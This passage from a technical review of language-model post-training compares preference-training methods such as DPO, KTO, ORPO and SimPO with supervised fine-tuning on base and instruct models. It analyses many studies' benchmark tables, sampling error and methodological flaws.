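$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1+\lambda)\log p_w - \lambda\log(1-p_l)$$

so it raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one without comparing them.

The first ORPO models scored well, but the comparisons don't show that one training stage is better than two. Llama-2 7B, trained only on UltraFeedback, won 9.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 5.0% for Meta's own chat model of that size. Mistral-7B scored 11.3%, about level with a Zephyr model at 11.0%. These rivals had trained on different data, and the controlled baselines were weak. When Hong and colleagues ran SFT and then DPO on Llama-2, the outputs were too poor to evaluate.

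### One stage against two

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on UltraFeedback alone, using its preferred answers for SFT and its pairs for preference training. They tuned each method and gave the one-stage runs two passes over the data, so both routes had a similar amount of training. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

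| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the base model | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT, then the full loss with its SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT, then the preference term only | 24.1 | 16.4 |

SFT alone scored 6.7, and SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4. Moving ORPO's SFT term into a separate stage raised its score by more than 9 points, to about the level of DPO, with no new data. The same change raised ASFT's score by only 2 points.

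The middle row is relevant to running ORPO on a model that has already had SFT. Keeping the SFT term made both methods worse than dropping it, and worse than the one-stage runs, possibly because the term keeps pulling the model back towards the preferred answers in the dataset when the preference term could have taken it further. The model had already been trained on those same answers in the SFT stage, so the SFT term could add little.

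Gorbatovski and colleagues also added a beta to ORPO and ASFT. It multiplies the log-odds, much as DPO's beta multiplies the log-ratio, and the original methods in effect fix it at 1. Tuning it on Llama 3.1 8B, this time after SFT on UltraChat, added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, tuning it raised the win rate by 7 points for ORPO and 43 for ASFT. The lack of a tunable beta therefore explains much of ASFT's weakness.

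With both changes in place, they compared eight methods on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and ran a maths test on Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters. On the 7 and 8 billion parameter chat models, methods that compare the two answers, such as DPO and ORPO, did better than methods that score each answer separately. The differences on the 3 billion parameter model were small and inconsistent.

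### How much SFT is enough?

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how much SFT the base model needed by training Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 dialogues and then applying each preference method. With 5–10% of the dialogues, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000, the models reached at least 95% of their full-data scores on AlpacaEval 2. All the methods did much better after this small amount of SFT than when applied directly to the base model.

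The test put the base model at some disadvantage, because the researchers had tuned the learning rates and betas on models that had already gone through SFT. For their one-stage runs from the base model, they had tried learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, at least six times the highest rate in this test.

KTO was not among the eight methods, so the study does not directly contradict the KTO paper. The most similar method is APO-Zero, whose loss on a pair is, apart from a constant, KTO's loss with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. APO-Zero also benefited from SFT. But according to the KTO paper, training without SFT requires estimating the reference point, which APO-Zero does not do. Whether properly tuned KTO would still need those 10,000 dialogues is an open question.

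There is little practical reason to test whether preference training can replace SFT on a base model, since SFT on 10,000 dialogues takes little compute. Mistral kept the SFT stage for *Ministral 3*, and *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* runs SFT on its base models first, while its instruct models go straight to preference training.

### What carries over to an instruct model

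These experiments are most useful for showing what SFT adds to a base model. A few thousand dialogues can teach an 8-billion-parameter model to answer in the chat format and then stop, though they can't teach it much about bread or arithmetic. They also produce a better reference model, which gives a reasonable probability to the kind of answer in the preference data. An instruct model already has these properties, so it is very unlikely to fail as the DPO-only Mistral did. The Zephyr ablation is therefore a poor argument against skipping SFT when starting from an instruct model.

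The KTO result is an equally poor argument for skipping SFT when starting from an instruct model. It shows that KTO can sometimes work without SFT, but an instruct model has already been through its developer's SFT. DPO's failure on base models isn't evidence against using it on an instruct model either.

Base-model experiments can't show whether the developer's SFT is close enough to the adapter's task. In one test, Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on news summaries and then with DPO on preferences about Reddit summaries. Its win rate was 67.8% on Reddit posts and 56.8% on news articles. The model could already write a summary and stop, but adding a stage of SFT on Reddit summaries before DPO raised these rates to 91.9% and 65.6%.

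An instruct model has had much broader SFT than this one, so further SFT should help less with ordinary chat. It is more likely to help when the preference data follow an unusual format, such as a fixed template for medical notes. Only experiments that start from instruct models can measure the gain. Saeidi and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons and also tested a base-model scenario.

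## Does starting from an instruct model work as well as SFT followed by alignment?

A proper test would train two copies of the same instruct model on the same preference data. One copy would go straight to preference training (the no-SFT route), and the other would go through a new SFT stage first (the SFT-first route from an instruct model). The test would also need scores for the original instruct model, to show whether the better copy had improved or had only been damaged less by training. A third copy given only the new SFT would help separate the effects of the two stages.

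A fair comparison also requires a well-tuned SFT stage. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that lowering the SFT learning rate on Llama-3 and Mistral base models, with the DPO settings unchanged, improved the SFT models moderately and the models after DPO a lot. A study that runs SFT at the usual rate may therefore make the SFT-first route look worse than it is. The choice of SFT data also affects the comparison. Using only the preferred answers from the preference data gives the SFT-first copy nothing new to learn from, while using fresh answers gives it more information than the copy that skips SFT.

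The evidence suggests that people can usually skip a second SFT for general chat, but skipping it hurts results when the model must learn a kind of answer it rarely gives. This evidence is thin, and most studies lack at least one of the four arms of the comparison. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) ran all four on a chat model for Southeast Asian languages. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) tested five models on programming but did not run preference training alone.

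| Study | Instruct model | Untouched | New SFT only | Preference training only | New SFT, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Gemma-2-9B-it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sivapiran and Uddin | Five, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
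| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lim and colleagues | SEA-Lion-v2.1-Instruct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### SFT or preference training on the same instruct model

Saeidi and colleagues tested DPO, KTO, IPO and CPO from three starting points. (CPO, short for Contrastive Preference Optimization, combines an SFT loss with a version of the DPO loss that has no reference model.) The starting points were:

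1. Mistral-7B-v0.1 after SFT on UltraChat
2. Mistral-7B-v0.1 itself, a base model
3. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with no further SFT.

Every preference run trained for one epoch on pairs from UltraFeedback, with beta at 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is low for KTO. The table gives the results for the instruct model. The last column is the average score on seven tests of common sense, logic and causal reasoning.

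| Training of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat | 7.47 | 49.46 | 37.68 | 69.30 |
| DPO | 7.51 | 68.22 | 33.58 | 70.34 |
| KTO | 7.51 | 66.97 | 38.28 | 70.62 |
| IPO | 7.60 | 66.97 | 38.05 | 70.25 |
| CPO | 7.08 | 63.90 | 38.51 | 67.95 |

The "SFT" row shows Mistral's released model after further training on UltraChat, so the table compares SFT and preference training as alternatives. It has no row for the released model without further training and none for SFT followed by preference training. It therefore can't show whether a second round of SFT would have helped DPO or KTO.

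On MT-Bench, SFT, DPO, KTO and IPO score about the same. KTO leads according to the paper's text, but IPO leads in its table, and gaps this small mean little on 80 questions. The paper lacks a baseline for this benchmark, but Meng and colleagues scored the untouched Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 at 7.5 with GPT-4 as the judge. So further SFT, DPO and KTO all left the model about where it was, and CPO seems to have made it worse. On GSM8K, DPO is 4 points below SFT, about twice the standard error of the difference, while the other methods are within a point of SFT.

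The large gap is on TruthfulQA. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that preference training on an instruct model greatly improves truthfulness. But the same scores would appear if the released instruct model already scored about 67 and SFT on UltraChat lowered it to 49. Their other results make this the more likely explanation. When they started from the UltraChat-trained version of Mistral-7B-v0.1, which scored 43.73, the same four methods and the same preference pairs changed the score by between −2.4 and +2.2 points. They are unlikely to have added 14 to 19 points to a model that had already received much more training.

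The results for Mistral-7B-v0.1 also suggest that UltraChat did some harm.

| Training of Mistral-7B-v0.1 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| SFT, then DPO | 30.62 | 44.78 |
| DPO only | 36.01 | 51.20 |
| SFT, then KTO | 34.72 | 45.90 |
| KTO only | 42.15 | 52.98 |

Both methods did better on these tests without the SFT stage. But on MT-Bench, DPO without SFT scored below the SFT model, and KTO without SFT roughly matched it. This fits the finding from base models that SFT mainly teaches the chat format, which GSM8K and TruthfulQA hardly test.

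After DPO, the instruct model scores 68.22 on TruthfulQA and the UltraChat-trained model scores 44.78. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of skipping SFT, because the two runs started from different Mistral releases and only the instruct release had been through Mistral's own post-training.

Saeidi and colleagues presented the study at a student workshop in July 2025, and its tables contain at least one error. They list the reasoning average for SFT followed by DPO as 65.64, but the seven underlying scores average 68.29. Because 65.64 is below the SFT model's 66.09, the error makes DPO look slightly harmful to reasoning when it actually raised the average.

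Starting from the UltraChat-trained model, all four methods reached their best MT-Bench scores with only 1,000 to 10,000 pairs. Saeidi and colleagues think this is because SFT had already done much of the aligning. A developer's post-training might have the same effect, in which case people adapting an instruct model could save work by using a similarly small number of pairs. But the study varied the amount of data only for the UltraChat-trained model.

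### How much preference training adds to an untouched instruct model

Meng and colleagues' Base and Instruct set-ups for SimPO show how much preference training can add without an SFT stage. The Base models went through SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. In the Instruct set-up, released instruct models went straight to preference training on their own answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

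| Set-up | Before preference training | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 33.1 | 44.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |

DPO added 14.3 points to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more than the 12.0 it added to the Llama model whose only post-training was SFT on UltraChat. It also added more to the Mistral instruct model (9.7 points) than to the Mistral SFT model (6.7). So the developers' post-training had left room for improvement, at least on this benchmark.

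The Instruct set-up scores much higher, but this doesn't show that skipping SFT is better than doing it. The two Llama models are 22.1 points apart after DPO, and they were already 19.8 points apart before any preference training, so most of the advantage comes from the better starting model. The preference data also differ, since only the instruct models trained on their own answers. Meng and colleagues credit both the starting models and the data.

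They did not run a new SFT stage on the instruct models, but some of the methods they compared include an SFT loss on the preferred answer. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the four methods with this loss (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) scored between 26.9 and 31.3. The five without it (DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and R-DPO, a variant of DPO with a length penalty) scored between 33.1 and 44.7. This is consistent with the idea that copying more answers adds little to a model that already writes well, particularly when the answers are its own. The evidence is only indirect, because the methods differ in other ways too. The same split also appears on the Llama model in the Base set-up, and the two groups overlap on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

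AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, but people have also judged one of these models. Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's instruct model, using a stronger scoring model to choose the pairs. Gemma's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, it moved up from 36th place to 25th. The AlpacaEval result clearly exaggerates the improvement, since 72.4% is far above GPT-4 Turbo's 55.0%. But human voters did prefer the retrained model, which had no SFT beyond Google's.

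### What a second round of SFT does to an instruct model

Sivapiran and Uddin tested the base and instruct versions of five models on programming tasks. Each model's training data came from its own answers. To train for working code, they had each model write several solutions to each task and tested the solutions. Those that passed became preferred answers, and those that failed became rejected answers. For qualities such as readability and style, they built separate pairs with prompts written for each quality. Each dataset had between 31,000 and 73,000 pairs.

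Both pathways in the study, "pretrained-to-aligned" and "finetuned-to-aligned", include a new SFT stage on the preferred answers, followed by DPO or a related method called BoNBoN. Despite the pathways' names, the study therefore doesn't compare SFT-first and no-SFT routes, and it can't show how DPO alone would have done on the instruct models. It does show what happened to those models at each stage.

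The next table uses two of their measures. HumanEval+ measures the percentage of 164 programming problems that the model solves on its first try. CODAL uses a language model to rate code out of 10 for readability, style and similar qualities.

| Instruct version | HumanEval+, untouched | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | CODAL, untouched | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
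| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 52.4 | 50.6 | 5.42 | 5.15 | 6.53 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31.7 | 33.5 | 31.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 62.8 | 58.5 | 62.8 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 64.0 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 6.19 | 6.26 | 6.20 |

HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, and chance could explain any single change in those columns. Together, the changes show no sign that the second SFT helped. The one large gain in the table is on CODAL, where Llama-3's score rose from 5.15 to 6.53 during DPO, after SFT had lowered it slightly. Without an arm that skips the SFT stage, we can't tell whether DPO would have achieved this gain on its own.

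Llama-3 also offers the clearest contrast between base and instruct versions. SFT raised the base version's results and lowered the instruct version's on all five scores for working and efficient code in the paper's main table. Sivapiran and Uddin argue that SFT on preferred answers does not cause forgetting, partly because some base models also got worse at this stage. They may be right about the other models, but Llama-3's instruct version seems to have lost some of what Meta had taught it. The base versions still had more to gain from SFT because they started so far behind. Even after SFT and alignment, all five base models scored lower on HumanEval+ than the instruct versions did without further training.

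The paper's summaries are less reliable than its tables. It gives two figures, 51.4% and 15.8%, for how often alignment improved the functional scores of instruct models, presumably because it counts small changes differently in each. A more useful finding for people adapting a model is that models whose scores fell during SFT fully recovered in only 25% of cases, so it makes sense to test the model after any second SFT and before preference training.

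### The same preference training with and without SFT first

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback by both routes.

| Training of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Beta | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then KTO | 0.10 | 13.01 | 32.39 | 61.11 |
| KTO only | 0.50 | 16.63 | 20.41 | 60.35 |

The GSM8K scores are effectively equal. On AlpacaEval, KTO without SFT scores 3.6 points higher, about twice the standard error, so skipping SFT probably helped there. On BIG-Bench Hard, the model trained with SFT first scores 12 points higher. That benchmark has several thousand questions, so the gap is far too large to be chance.

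This last result is hard to interpret without the untouched model's score. That model could have scored 20%, which would mean SFT taught it something, or 50%, which would mean both routes made it worse, KTO alone more so. Both reported scores are very low for a model that solves 60% of GSM8K, and 20% is roughly what guessing would get, since many BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer only a few options. Because the scoring requires an exact match with the expected answer, the most likely explanation is that the model often gave its answer in the wrong form and that SFT reduced this problem. If so, the 12-point gap reflects a difference in format more than in reasoning.

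The rows also use different values of beta, because each uses the settings that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for that route. This is fair to someone choosing between tuned recipes, but the SFT stage may not be responsible for the whole difference between the rows.

Lim and colleagues, mainly at the Singaporean government agency GovTech, avoid most of these problems. They wanted a chat model to stop producing abuse in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. They started from SEA-Lion-v2.1-Instruct, a version of Llama 3 8B with no explicit safety training. For unsafe prompts, built around toxic posts from local forums, they used SEA-Lion's reply as the bad answer and had GPT-4o write a refusal as the good one. For safe prompts, they used SEA-Lion's reply as a good answer, with no bad answer to pair with it. KTO could use all of this data, but DPO needs pairs, so it could use only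 the unsafe prompts.

They then tested each model on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts. TOXIGEN, in the last column, is a separate test with statements about 13 minority groups. All figures are percentages.

| Training of SEA-Lion-v2.1-Instruct | Refuses unsafe prompts | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | Toxic replies on TOXIGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 50.5 | 0.2 | 19.5 |
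| SFT | 98.5 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| KTO | 76.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| DPO | 92.7 | 7.4 | 69.4 | 6.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4 | 8.1 | 24.0 | 5.5 |

The two KTO rows come closest to the ideal test. The model trained with SFT first refused far more unsafe prompts and fewer safe ones than the model trained without it, and it produced less toxic text on TOXIGEN. Because there were so many prompts, the sampling error on the refusal rates is below half a percentage point, although another training run could differ by more than that.

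KTO alone gave fewer toxic replies than SFT with KTO (5.5% against 8.7%, second column), but the refusal rate is probably the better guide. The model with SFT and KTO refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts, so nearly all of its "toxic" replies must have been refusals. The toxicity classifier probably flagged them because they repeated or described the abuse. The paper's headline claim is a 99% cut in toxicity, but the toxicity rate fell by 83%, from 50.5% to 8.7%. The 99% figure matches the fall in unsafe prompts that the model did not refuse, from 90.7% to 0.4%.

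After DPO alone, the model refused 69.4% of safe prompts, and running SFT first cut this to 24.0%. Much of that benefit probably came from extra data, because the SFT stage included safe prompts that were missing from the DPO data. Lim and colleagues tested this by running KTO after SFT on the unsafe prompts only, and the model then refused 30.6% of safe prompts instead of 1.0%. Anyone using DPO without SFT for safety training should therefore add pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a needless refusal.

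Lim and colleagues think SFT helps KTO by keeping training stable. With KTO alone, the KL divergence from the starting model rose suddenly, and the model then learnt less from the unsafe examples. But when they modified KTO to reduce these swings, the model still refused only 75.2% of unsafe prompts, so the instability is unlikely to be the main reason for the low refusal rate.

The second SFT lowered performance on a set of general benchmarks. The average relative change from the original model was +2.1% after KTO alone, −2.9% after SFT alone and −2.9% after SFT followed by KTO. Lim and colleagues consider the loss minimal, and it may well be worth it for a safety project. But for someone who only wants a slightly friendlier assistant, the 5-point gap between KTO with and without SFT is a good reason to skip SFT.

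### The case that a second SFT is redundant or harmful

The best argument for skipping SFT is that it trains a model to copy answers that may be worse than its own. Mistral and Meta had much better data and far more experience with their models than most people who adapt them. SFT on UltraChat, whose answers came from GPT-3.5, teaches the model to answer more like GPT-3.5. This account fits the probable fall on TruthfulQA in the Mistral experiment, the lower coding scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Ding and Wang's finding that all eight public SFT datasets lowered the general scores of Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

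SFT also penalises good answers that are not in the data. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) notes that the SFT loss reaches its minimum only when the model always writes the preferred answer, whereas the DPO loss can reach its minimum while the model still writes others. An instruct model may be able to give ten good explanations of why bread goes stale. SFT on one of them, A, makes the other nine less likely, while DPO with A preferred to B mainly trains the model to avoid answers like B.

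A separate SFT stage adds little when the preference data already contain everything in the SFT data. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) shows this on a very simple task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT alone, 89.46% with DPO alone and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO. The preferred answer in each pair was in effect the correct label, so DPO had access to nearly the same information as SFT. Similarly, Pang and colleagues found that when they trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on maths problems, an SFT stage on the preferred solutions added nothing to DPO with a likelihood term.

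This is a strong case against SFT on generic chat data, or on answers that the preference stage will use anyway, but not against all SFT. Ding and Wang avoided the loss in general scores when they used data that resembled the instruct model's original training. A lower learning rate might also have reduced the harm in the other studies.

### The case that new content or a new format needs SFT

Preference training can only reinforce answers in its training data, so when the model generates those answers itself, training can only reinforce things the model already does. For example, a clinic might want every medical note in a fixed template that the instruct model follows once in 1,000 answers. If the clinic samples five answers to each of 10,000 prompts, it gets a correctly formatted answer for only about 50 prompts. If a short SFT stage first raises the model's rate to one in two, about 94%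 of the prompts will produce both a correct and an incorrect answer to compare.

The clinic could have its staff write the preferred notes instead, but DPO might still stop too early. Suppose the instruct model gives a templated note a log-probability 60 lower than its usual free-form note. With beta at 0.1, the weight on DPO's gradient falls to a fifth of its initial value once the gap has narrowed by 22. The model would still be very unlikely to write the templated note, and closing the remaining gap of 38 would be slow. SFT would keep raising the templated note's probability until the note is likely in absolute terms.

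DPO also allows the model to move to an answer outside the pair, as the earlier three-answer examples showed. This is often harmless in open-ended chat, but a clinic that needs one particular template can't accept a third format.

The Singlish study provides the best experimental support. SEA-Lion refused only 9.3% of unsafe prompts before training, so refusing abusive requests in Singlish was close to a new behaviour for it. SFT alone raised the refusal rate to 98.5%, while KTO alone raised it to 76.5%. Mistral-7B-Instruct could already hold a conversation, which would explain why training on UltraChat did not improve its MT-Bench score.

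Other studies suggest the same, although none tests skipping SFT on a model known to be an instruct model. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) set out to make a model answer questions in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Seven experts spent about a year producing 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs. The team added these to a much larger set of post-training data and trained three versions of a Gemma 3 4B model that had just had further pretraining on Arabic and English text. The baseline used none of the experts' data, the second version used their example answers, and the third used both the answers and the pairs.

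Three senior experts then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the version trained on the example answers in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%, with the rest ties or joint failures. Adding the preference pairs to the example answers made much less difference. The experts preferred the version with both in 28.0% of judgements and the version with only the example answers in 20.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

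This suggests that a small number of good examples can teach a model new content, but it doesn't show that preference pairs can't. The experts had written the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs, so the pairs mostly repeated what the examples had already taught. Sencar and colleagues didn't train a version with the pairs but without the examples. The experts also seldom agreed on individual questions when they compared the two best models. Sencar and colleagues mixed their examples into 2.9 million others to avoid giving them too much weight, but someone adapting an instruct model can't copy this set-up because they don't have the developer's data.

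*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to write reasoning in an unusual format that a program can check. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone solved another 8. DPO mainly made the models more consistent, so SFT seems to have taught most of the skill that the training added.

The result can also depend on the quality of the preference pairs. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that DPO did worse than plain SFT at making a model follow instructions reliably. The rejected answers came from a strong model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the researchers suspect that penalizing them too heavily pushed the trained model in the wrong direction. Someone who has good example answers but unsuitable rejected ones may therefore get more from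 SFT than from DPO.

Teaching a model new content or a new format requires training on good example answers, but this need not be a separate stage. For the clinic, DPO with a likelihood term might teach the template and the preferences in one run, if the staff had written the preferred notes. Anyone adapting an instruct model can get a good idea of whether it needs such training by first sampling a few answers to each of about a hundred prompts. If the model already gives acceptable answers to most of them, it will learn little from new example answers.

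## Do the results hold across recent model families?

The results hold in part. On instruct models released in 2024 and 2025, preference training without new SFT can still add more than 20 points on the task it trains, but gains on other tasks are mostly too small to measure. DPO tends to beat KTO on larger models, while on smaller ones neither is clearly better. Two studies from 2026 compare methods across several instruct models, but neither includes a method called RPO, so the evidence for RPO still comes from Llama 3 and older models.

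### How much preference training adds to a released model

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. They label the starting models "Base", but all three are public instruct checkpoints, so every run skipped the SFT stage. Each run made one pass over a version of UltraFeedback, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the models' MT-Bench answers out of 10. Two of the methods, PPO and GRPO, use reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each for beating the group's average.

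| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.33 | 7.35 | 4.84 |
| DPO | 6.45 | 7.39 | 4.70 |
| KTO | 6.31 | 7.28 | 4.70 |
| SimPO | 6.62 | 7.33 | 4.59 |
| PPO | 6.23 | 7.37 | 4.94 |
| GRPO | 6.36 | 7.35 | 4.69 |
| ORPO | 2.12 | 5.41 | 4.70 |

Apart from ORPO, no method changed any model's score by more than 0.3 points. Sinha and colleagues give no error bars, but each score averages 80 graded turns. If single grades have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which is plausible on this scale, each average has a standard error of about 0.3, so none of these small changes can be distinguished from chance. Sun and colleagues had the same problem with MT-Bench at NVIDIA. During their preference training, the win rate rose clearly, while the MT-Bench score fluctuated without a trend.

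Sinha and colleagues also trained the models cautiously. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, KTO and SimPO. That rate is usual for DPO when all the weights are trainable, but LoRA normally needs a much higher one. The preference data came from other models, most of them older than the ones being trained. Meng and colleagues instead trained instruct models on the models' own answers, ranked by a separate scoring model, and got gains of 10 to 14 points with DPO. The table therefore suggests that one cautious pass over a public dataset is unlikely to produce a noticeably better assistant, but it doesn't show that these three models had nothing left to gain.

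Gains are much larger when models are trained and tested on the same narrow task. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and tested them on its 1,319 test problems. Li chose instruct checkpoints because most people who adapt models start from them. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers, while SFT used the dataset's reference solutions. The study compares SFT and preference training as alternatives and doesn't test one after the other. Li's software implements 51 algorithms, but the comparison across sizes covers eight, and only five ran at 7 billion parameters.

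| Training of Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | – | 81.35 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |
| GRPO | 32.45 | 58.00 | – | – |

The 3B column looks strange because these scores count an answer only if it is in the required format. When a looser script accepted the right number in other formats, the untouched 3B model scored 62.9%. By that count, training made the model much worse, with scores of 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. Li presents SFT and DPO as improvements at this size, but only the formatting improved. Some of DPO's 8-point gain at 7B may also come from formatting, but Li gives no looser count for the untouched 7B model to check this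 against.

The gains did not transfer to other kinds of questions. On three multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense, the 1.5B model averaged 59.3% before training and between 59.0% and 59.5% afterwards. The 7B model started at 68.9% and ended between 68.4% and 69.1%. The narrow training did no visible harm on these tests, but they don't measure how well a model chats.

*THaLLE* (2024), an older report from the Thai research group KBTG Labs, compares two model families on the same task. The group trained Llama3-8B-instruct and Qwen2-7B-instruct to answer multiple-choice questions from the exam for financial analysts. For DPO, they paired the correct choice and its explanation with a wrong choice and the model's own faulty reasoning. The group writes that DPO without SFT was effective on Llama 3 but had limited effect on Qwen2, and suspects this is because the models' developers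 trained them differently.

The published scores don't show this contrast. Across the three mock exams (2,279 questions), DPO raised Llama's accuracy from 58.3% to 59.5% and Qwen's from 62.1% to 63.2%. Both gains are about the size of the sampling error. The group also says DPO needed substantially different settings for each model, so the remark about Qwen2 may refer to earlier runs. SFT on the correct answers and explanations did better on both models, reaching 60.8% for Llama and 68.7% for Qwen. This fits the earlier finding that example answers help most when the material is new to the model. KBTG Labs did not report a run with SFT followed by DPO.

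### Does the best method depend on model size?

Among the methods Li tested that train on fixed data, SFT was the best or nearly the best for models of up to 3 billion parameters, but the worst at 7 billion. SimPO rose from last place to first. Li attributes the reversal to model size.

SFT's fall in the ranking looks real, since by the looser count it scored highest of the five fixed-data methods at 1.5B and lowest at 7B. A likely reason is that a 7B model already solves most of these problems, and its own solutions may be better than the reference solutions that SFT trains it to copy. The 1.5B model solved fewer than a third in the required format, so it had more to learn from the reference solutions.

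SimPO's rise is less convincing. By the looser count at 7B, DPO leads with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and SFT (80.3%). As Li acknowledges, SimPO won only because it followed the required answer format more reliably.

Li's settings probably hurt SimPO at the smaller sizes. SimPO trains the model so that the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β, where γ is the target margin. Li set γ to 0.5 and β to 0.1, which gives a target difference of 5, so the preferred answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as the rejected answer's. Almost no realistic pair reaches that ratio, so the push on each pair stays close to full strength. Sinha and colleagues used a γ of 1 and a β of 2, for a target of 0.5, and SimPO got the highest score of any method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. However, the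 poor settings don't explain why SimPO recovered at 7B.

Li's runs differed in more than model size. The 7B runs used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes trained all the weights, though Li compared the two methods at 3B and found little difference. The 0.5B models were given no worked examples in the prompt, while the 1.5B and 7B models were given eight. Training also took 330 minutes or more at 7B but about 12 minutes at 3B. A model a little over twice as large should not need 27 times as long, so the 7B models may have had more training or a different set-up. Despite these differences, Li's advice to test methods at the size that will be used is sound.

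### How much the loss function matters

Li also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 20 preference losses, five times each. After correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes the score by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size, 10 for the type of training and 9 for training on newly generated answers instead of a fixed set.

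The 1-point figure is too low. Even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two worst losses, the averages range from 45.8% to 53.9%. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. With only five runs per loss and such a strict threshold, the test was likely to miss gains of that size, which would be useful to someone adapting a model.

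Li also discovered that a software default had fixed the order of the training data, so repeated runs that should have differed by random seed were often identical. Li corrected this and repeated the main comparisons at 1.5B and 3B. However, for 12 of the 20 loss functions tested, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Identical runs should produce identical models, so this is hard to reconcile with the differences in the runs' scores.

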